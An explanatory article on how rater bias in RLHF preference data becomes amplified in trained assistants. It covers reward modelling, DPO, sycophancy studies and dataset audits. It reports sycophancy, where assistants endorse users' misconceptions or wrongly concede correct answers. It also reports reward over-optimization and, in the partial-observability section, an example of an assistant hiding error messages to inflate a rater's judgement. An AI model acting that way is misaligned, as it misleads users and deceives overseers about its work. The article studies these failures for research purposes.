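# Rater bias in RLHF preference data and how developers disclose it

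## How human ratings shape a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers begin with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. They turn it into a chat assistant partly by showing people two or more answers to the same prompt and recording which one each person prefers. These raters may be contractors, crowd workers, experts or ordinary users who click a feedback button. Their choices form a preference dataset, and training on it makes the assistant more likely to produce the kind of answer they chose.

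Rater bias is a systematic tendency to favour answers for a feature that the developer did not mean raters to judge, such as length, tidy formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. A model trained on raters' choices can learn this bias along with what makes an answer good. Very different kinds of evidence bear on how strong these biases are, how far they carry over into finished assistants and what developers tell the public about them. All three questions depend on how training uses a choice between two answers to change a model.

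### From prompt to tuned assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the oldest and fullest public accounts of the process. It describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. To collect comparisons, the team then gathered some 33,000 prompts, most of which customers had typed into OpenAI's testing interface. The model produced four to nine answers to each prompt. Following written instructions, a contractor scored every answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the set from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset contained far more pairs than prompts. To save money, the team assigned most comparisons to only one contractor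 each.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either answer. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being picked if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

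The formula assumes that each answer to a prompt has one score, that all raters share it, and that only the gap between two scores affects the choice. It treats everything else that influences a rater as chance. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert objects that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions that a single number can't capture. The formula can also count a bias that raters share as part of an answer's score. Suppose that raters faced with two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. Because the formula has no separate term for length, the best fit scores the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, as if it were better.

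Finally, the developer tunes the assistant against the reward model. The assistant answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in OpenAI's case) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the assistant close to its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw. For each answer, the quantity to maximise is

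r(answer) − β log[π(answer) / π_start(answer)]

where π is the probability that the assistant now gives to the answer, π_start is the probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. No human reads the answers during this stage, and a small lean in the ratings can grow here into a large one in the assistant.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the assistant on the preference pairs themselves, a method now known as DPO. Their derivation starts from a known result: the assistant that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β). Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the assistant's own probabilities, as β log[π(answer) / π_start(answer)] plus a term that is the same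 for every answer to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs:

−log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)])

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is simpler and needs less compute than the full pipeline, but it uses the same data and makes the same assumption about raters. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, DPO, like the full pipeline, pushes the model towards longer answers. It also produces no separate scoring model that the developer could test for this bias, although the developer can still calculate an implicit score from the probabilities.

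### What a single choice can mean

A user might ask a chat assistant for the capital of Australia. Answer A is "Canberra." Answer B also gives Canberra, but takes about a hundred words because it restates the question, says that capitals matter to a country's political life and offers further help. A rater picks B. The dataset records this choice but usually not the reason for it.

The rater's choice of B may reflect bias. In that case, B's length or apparent effort swayed the rater, even though the developer wanted a judgement of helpfulness and the extra words help nobody. This bias favours the same kind of answer across prompts and raters, so collecting more ratings only measures it more precisely. The choice may instead be random error, because the rater skimmed or clicked the wrong button. Such errors occur in both directions and average out with enough ratings.

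Honest disagreement is a separate case, in which raters differ but none has made a mistake. One rater likes a conversational reply, another wants a single word, and a hundred more raters would still be divided. A preference for the longer reply can also be legitimate. If B had used its hundred words to explain how Canberra was built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and the user had been a pupil doing homework, B would have been the better answer.

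When several people rate the same pair of answers, researchers can estimate how much raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. They set aside cases where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference, and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then coded a sample of these disagreements by hand and identified verbosity as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Outright errors in the answers were a cause in only 14% and 24%. In one case involving verbosity, raters were split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The coding depends on judgement, and the coders agreed with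 one another only moderately. Still, the result is evidence against treating every dissenting vote as noise.

Bias is hard to distinguish from a legitimate preference. Raters may favor longer answers, for example, but longer answers often contain more information. Collecting more ratings can't resolve this. The clearest test is a counterfactual pair, two answers written to differ in only one feature, so that a consistent preference for one of them must be due to that feature.

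### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter the data through the answers raters are given to compare, the instructions, the interface, the order of the answers, the time allowed, gaps in raters' expertise, their backgrounds, and how their votes are combined.

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Developers usually generate both answers with the model in training or closely related models, because feedback on a model's own outputs improves it most. If the good answers in that pool are also the long ones, even a faultless rater will produce data in which longer answers tend to win.

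Written instructions define what "better" means, and they can create bias as well as limit it. OpenAI's guidance for its final evaluations of InstructGPT counted "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. OpenAI also told raters to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The order of priorities also matters. Contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations.

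The rating interface also affects raters' choices in smaller ways. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia gave raters six grades of preference and no option to call two valid answers equal, hoping to discourage noncommittal ratings. A rater who sees no real difference must still choose, and may do so based on a surface feature. OpenAI instead encouraged ties, then dropped them before training. In Nvidia's data, raters preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Showing the same pairs in both orders would separate these two explanations.

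Raters who hurry are more likely to judge responses by surface features. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often pay raters by the example, which rewards cutting corners. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) draws on established psychological findings that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure.

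However, raters with more time may still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. A rater who cannot check an answer has to judge it by how it sounds, and a confidently worded wrong answer can sound very good. OpenAI told contractors to skip tasks beyond their expertise. This keeps some bad ratings out of the data, but it requires raters to notice what they do not know.

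Nineteen of OpenAI's contract raters answered a voluntary survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. OpenAI had selected its contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, which Casper and colleagues call a clear selection effect. However, a second group of raters, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models also predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters nearly as well as those of the raters they had learned from (69.6% against 72.4%). These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely absorbed the quirks of a few individuals, but they cannot reveal a bias that both groups share.

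Bias can enter last when developers combine the raters' votes. Nvidia collected three to five votes on most pairs, averaged the three most similar, and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. It discarded another 22% of samples because their average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that gain comes from deleting the disagreements. High agreement also does not rule out bias, since raters may agree because they all like long answers.

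Keeping the contested pairs causes a different problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained by standard methods scored the winning answer about as far ahead of the other when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer was better at recognising the contested pairs.

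### The mix of feedback in 2026

Comparisons by paid raters are now one source of feedback among several. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it weighs many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. That spring it had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Clicks are plentiful and come from real use, but the person clicking has no written instructions and is usually judging a reply to their own message. OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Paid raters raise the same concern. Lambert mentions that practitioners have not settled whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers to it, given the risk of sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy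 or sound advice).

A program can judge replies on some tasks, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or checking that a reply requested in lower case contains no capitals. These checks do not reward length or charm. Lambert observes that human preference remains most useful where no right answer exists, such as in choosing the better poem or the kinder tone. Raters' bias is also hardest to distinguish from their taste on these tasks.

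Lambert's textbook states that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its public report on that model's training and testing, says the training data include material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, attributes part of that model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. Neither description gives the share of grading that people did.

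AI feedback, in which a model makes the preference judgement, may not avoid human bias, because many AI judges have themselves learned from human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges fine-tuned on such data inevitably inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. Fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments.

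*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The humans chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. In judgments of overall quality, the gap vanished when the two answers were close in length and widened to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also differed in content, so neither percentage measures length bias alone, but the gap is still informative because humans and judges saw the same answers. Only one annotator labelled each pair.

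Using several AI judges did not remove the problem. The five best agreed with one another more than with the humans, and when one of them disagreed with the human label, another did too on the same comparison 69% of the time. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. But the judges cannot have inherited all their biases from human raters, because they tended to favour the first answer, whereas Nvidia's human raters had leaned slightly towards the second. A developer who replaces people with AI judges may therefore keep some of the human biases and add new ones.

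## Why a small rater bias can become a large model bias

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for bias, but it is easy to add one. Let q stand for the quality that the developer wants raters to judge, and z for a feature that should not count, such as length. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B) then become

log[P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)] = [q(A) − q(B)] + b × [z(A) − z(B)]

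The number b is the strength of the bias. When b is 0, the formula reduces to the original. When b is positive, raters lean towards answers with more of the feature z, and a large enough difference in z outweighs a real difference in quality.

A reward model fits these choices with only one score per answer. The best-fitting score is r = q + bz, plus an arbitrary constant. It predicts the raters perfectly, so the bias it includes is not a statistical error. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which describes a method for removing such biases, makes the same point about a real preference dataset: reward models learn surface cues because those cues predict which answer raters chose.

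### Why more ratings leave the bias in place

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers and pick the longer one 55% of the time. If the difference in length, z, is set to 1, the bias b is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With 100 ratings of such pairs, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is also about 0.20, so the estimate could easily come out near zero. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.02. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, but the bias remains, so the estimate settles at 0.20 instead of 0.

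*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the standard fitting method recovers the true parameters when choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The biased choices follow it with q + bz in place of q, so the method recovers q + bz. The usual justification for the formula makes this easy to miss. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, it treats annotators' biases as random scatter around a true value, but a bias that most raters share moves the centre of that scatter.

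Giving more weight to reliable raters does not solve the problem either. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes CrowdBT, a method that estimates how well qualified each rater is. This helps against careless raters, but a rater who shares the majority's preference for longer answers will agree with the majority and so look reliable.

A bias that affects only some raters does not disappear in a large dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point while developing a hypothesis that distressing work shifts what raters prefer. If a fraction f of the ratings shifts by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many ratings there are. For example, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the ratings moves an even split to 53%, which gives a reward gap of about 0.12. Raters who work under the same conditions may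 also err together. In the paper's illustrative example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not reduce it. Nobody has yet measured the shift or the correlation in RLHF data.

### From a reward gap to a habit

A reward gap of 0.20 is small, but tuning can make a great deal of it. The derivation of DPO started from the result that the best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The reason is that, at the best balance, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so reward minus penalty must come out the same for every answer. For any two answers, it follows that

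odds after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(reward gap / β)

With a reward gap of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. An assistant that initially gave the longer answer half the time now gives it about 88% of the time.

| β | Odds of the longer answer multiply by | Share of longer answers, starting from 50% | Share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
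| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |

Tuning multiplies the assistant's starting odds by the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, an assistant that began at 50% reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, its starting odds are multiplied by the tenth power of the raters' odds. This exaggeration arises because the formula treats a 55% preference as a noisy reading of a definite difference in value, and tuning then optimizes for that difference. DPO has the same optimum, so it exaggerates the preference in the same way.

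The bias can also reverse a correct judgement. Suppose the shorter answer is better by 0.10 points. With unbiased ratings and β = 0.1, an assistant that initially gave each answer half the time would learn to give the shorter one 73% of the time. Adding the length bias of 0.20 puts the longer answer ahead by 0.10, so the assistant learns to give that one 73% of the time instead.

These figures depend on the scale of the scores as well as on β. A developer who halves every score and also halves β ends up with the same assistant, so a published β alone is little help in predicting how much a bias will grow.

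### When a bias towards agreement produces sycophancy

In practice, answers of two kinds differ in many ways at once, and their scores overlap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this case for prompts in which the user signals a false belief. It sorts the answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Its measure of rater bias, B, is the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer to the correcting one, averaged over all pairs with one answer of each kind. B corresponds to b in the simple model.

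They show that tuning changes the rate of endorsement by exactly

Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

Here A is 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correcting one, and Z is the average of e^(r/β). (Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here, so a larger value means stronger tuning.) The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers, and the covariance is positive when A and e^(r/β) tend to be high together. Sycophancy therefore grows when endorsing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers. The effect also depends on the starting model giving some answers of each kind. If it almost always corrects the false belief, moderate tuning has little endorsement to amplify.

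When the penalty is strong and tuning is gentle, the condition for sycophancy to rise is that endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. If raters' choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between those averages equals B, so a positive B guarantees some increase in sycophancy.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the reward model fits the raters imperfectly. The reward gap is then at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points lowers this bound by 0.22, which is enough to cancel the guarantee for a bias as large as the one in the length example.

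Shapira and colleagues also construct cases in which rater bias does not produce the expected drift. In one, raters compare four answers and their preferences form a cycle. Answers a and b endorse the user's belief, and c and d correct it. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94%, and c to b 64%. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce these preferences. The measured bias towards endorsement is 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores the endorsing answers 0.07 lower on average than the correcting ones. Real preferences form such cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

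Another of their examples involves rare, outstanding answers. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5% score 3. Endorsing answers have the higher average score. If the two kinds start out equally common, tuning with β = 1 raises endorsement to 58%. Lowering β to 0.5 tunes the model more strongly and cuts endorsement to 26%, because stronger tuning favors the few excellent corrections. The same bias can push an assistant in opposite directions depending on how strongly the developer tunes it.

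An overall preference rate can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers each beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but endorsing answers have a lower average reward than corrections, because reward is measured in log-odds, where heavy losses count for more than narrow wins. Very gentle tuning would make endorsement slightly rarer, but stronger tuning would discard the answers that nearly always lose and make endorsement more common.

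Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score endorsing answers above correcting ones. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. Endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a separate assistant and kept the one that scored highest. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. This supports the predicted direction of drift, although correcting answers scored higher on most prompts. The measured gap may also partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds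 of answer and did not control for length.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The right penalty is

max{0, β log(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the starting model's average of e^(r/β) over endorsing answers and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. Where endorsement earns a uniform bonus of 0.20, the formula simply takes 0.20 away. Of all the assistants that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalised one stays closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced. The method leaves any sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also needs a detector that can recognise endorsement during training, and an assistant tuned against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The paper proves that the correction is optimal in theory but does not test it, though it cites earlier work in which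 a penalty of this general kind reduced sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may favour answers that endorse a user's misconception because they share it. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### Pooling raters who want different things

So far b has stood for a bias that raters share. When raters want different things, the single score has to be a compromise between their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions applied. It shows that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, they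 beat the others.

Borda count gives little weight to how much each person cares. In one published example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning it lowers the answer's usefulness by 1 unit for each high-income student and raises it by 10 for each low-income student. If 80% of the students are high-income, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of the ratings go against the mention. The fitted reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds against mentioning the grant by 4¹⁰, or about a million. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse.

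Each student in this example is unbiased and reports a sincere preference. The distortion comes from combining those preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the combined ranking matches average usefulness when the unexplained variation is the same for every answer, as with ordinary carelessness. But they also prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a rater who picks A over B doesn't indicate whether the difference is trivial or vital. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices are also not enough to identify the groups of raters behind a mixed dataset, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

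Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since doing so can sometimes move the result closer to what they want.

As a partial fix, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves gave a harmful answer the higher score on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of their model, using the low end of each range as the score, did so on 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method works by detecting conflict in the data, so it can't detect a bias that every rater shares, such as a weakness for long answers.

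### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater who doesn't favor irrelevant features can still reward the wrong answer if they can't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models raters who see part of what an assistant did, form a belief about the rest, and choose according to the value they expect. Standard RLHF and DPO then both learn how good the work looks to such a rater.

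In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has to install two software packages, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can try the second installation while suppressing its error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the error. If the rater is too trusting, hiding errors earns the highest reward. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the assistant looks better than it otherwise would because the rater overestimates it more.

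The opposite error is also possible. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and the rater suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underrated. This could explain wordy answers even if no rater likes them.

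Their main theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. Suppose one assistant looks best to the rater but is not truly the best, and the truly best one looks worse. Then the assistant that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best one. Collecting more ratings does not change this.

A developer who knows exactly what raters believe can sometimes adjust the training method to correct for what they cannot see. In four small simulations where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action, this adjustment found the best action in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. When two outcomes look identical to raters, the developer can infer only an average value for the pair, even from infinitely many ratings. Real developers would also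 have to estimate raters' beliefs, which differ from person to person.

### Over-optimization, a separate source of error

The derivations above mostly take a reward model that matches the raters exactly. Real reward models learn from limited data, and the resulting errors can also grow during tuning. The best-known early study of this is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, a curve of the form

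true score = d × (a − c log d)

fitted well, where d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, measured by the average of log(π/π_start), and a and c are constants fitted to the data. More data and larger reward models raised the peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. They give the example of length: longer answers may be better within the training data, but the reward model extends the pattern to lengths at which it no longer holds. Suppose that the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve and that each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.20 to the reward. Under the exponential formula with β = 0.1, tuning raises the average length by two standard deviations. The typical tuned answer is then longer than about 98% of the original ones, a length few raters would have seen.

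*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) showed that the greatest achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. The trend held in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, even when random noise altered about a third of the labels.

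The noise in those experiments did not consistently favor any direction, however, and the stand-in for the human rater was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people actually want. Their curves therefore show the damage from copying raters imperfectly, but not the additional damage from rater bias, which would remain even if the copy were perfect.

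### What the mathematics assumes

The simple model treats b as one fixed number, but raters may favour length in an essay and dislike it in a text message. The exponential formula applies to a model that can adjust every answer's probability freely and is trained until the optimisation is complete. Actual training stops earlier, and training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. Shapira and colleagues likewise assume unlimited data and exact optimisation. Any of these differences could make the real effect smaller or larger than the shift from 50% to 88%.

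*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward also depends on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. Two developers could therefore hire the same raters, with the same biases, and still end up with different scores.

In this model, choices alone cannot separate bias from a legitimate preference, because only the sum q + bz affects what raters pick. Attributing part of the effect of length to q instead of b leaves every predicted choice the same. Researchers have used outside evidence about quality to measure raters' bias towards agreement in preference datasets, and experiments on tuned models have measured how much a preference for length grows in training.

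## What audits of preference datasets find

An audit of a preference dataset starts from choices that raters have already made. The auditor measures features of both answers in every pair, such as their length or how far they agree with the user, and estimates how well each difference predicts the choice. The usual tool is logistic regression. It has the same form as the biased Bradley-Terry formula, except that the auditor now knows the feature values z and solves for the strengths b:

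log[P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A)] = b₁ × [z₁(A) − z₁(B)] + b₂ × [z₂(A) − z₂(B)] + …

An audit's statistical model can include response quality only if someone has measured it. An auditor can add a proxy for quality, such as a correctness rating, as another feature.

### From recorded choices to a win rate

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pairs in which one answer is longer than the other, and some answers contain a bulleted list. The numbers in this example are invented.

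| Which answer has a list | Pairs | Longer answer won | Log-odds for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 400 | 280 (70%) | 0.85 |
| Both or neither | 500 | 275 (55%) | 0.20 |
| Only the shorter one | 100 | 39 (39%) | −0.45 |

The longer answer won 594 times, or 59% of the comparisons, but some of that is due to lists, which longer answers contain more often. When both answers have a list or neither does, the log-odds of the longer one winning are 0.20, which is the effect of length alone. A list adds 0.65 to the log-odds when only the longer answer has one and subtracts 0.65 when only the shorter one does. Regression estimates both coefficients at once, and it still works with dozens of features, which are too many to separate with a table.

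The sigmoid function converts a coefficient into a win rate. The length coefficient of 0.20 gives 55%. The list coefficient of 0.65 gives 65.7%, which is how often an answer with a list would beat an equally long answer without one. Some auditors report this as a gain of 16 points over an even split. Others report 31 points for the same preference, because they compare 65.7% with the 34.3% that the answer would win if only the other answer had a list. A coefficient changes the win rate most when the two answers are otherwise evenly matched. An answer that would win 80% of the time without a list gains only about 8 points from having one.

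Researchers corrected for length in some of the first RLHF work on language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models on human comparisons of summaries and noticed that the models had learned to write longer ones. Controlling for length cut the models' win rate against human-written reference summaries by about five points. The largest model still won about 65% of the time, so most of its advantage did not come from length.

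### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, audited 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, more concise or closer to the user's views. A regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

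With all else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or one of the other features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

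The regression included truthfulness, so agreement predicted raters' preferences even after accounting for the truthfulness GPT-4 could recognise. This control is imperfect because GPT-4 will have missed some errors. The agreement feature also combines beliefs with preferences, and an assistant should follow many preferences. Giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who mentions being vegetarian, for example, is not sycophancy.

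Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which agreeing with the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each endorsing answer was the one a reward model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. It may still understate the problem, because the workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

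The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on HH-RLHF, scored answers that endorsed a user's misconception above corrections without details 95% of the time. This figure probably reflects a preference for fuller answers as well as for agreement. When the corrections included an explanation, the endorsing answers usually scored lower, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

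Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The evidence linking this behaviour to the ratings is mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. They declined further when the researchers first prompted the reward model to favour truthful answers. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.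 These results fit a later mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the same rater bias can make an assistant more or less sycophantic.

### Hedged answers and unfamiliar ones

One audit also found that raters mildly disliked hedging but did not favor expressions of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had expected raters to reward confidence. They studied four datasets that the volunteer project OpenAssistant had used to train a public reward model, counting phrases that strengthen a claim ("I'm certain") and phrases that weaken it ("I think", "perhaps"). Strengthening phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones.

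Hedged answers are rejected slightly more often than they are chosen, with about 50 among the rejected answers and 45 among the chosen in 1,000 pairs. The counts do not control for length or accuracy, and a hedged answer may lose because it is also vague. One of the four datasets appears from its name to be synthetic, so people may not have made all the choices.

The reward model showed a much larger gap. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point difference between plain and hedged statements would mean that the plain one wins more than 99% of the time. No rater in these datasets favored plain statements nearly that often. Part of the gap may come from the test, which scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, text that raters rarely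 see.

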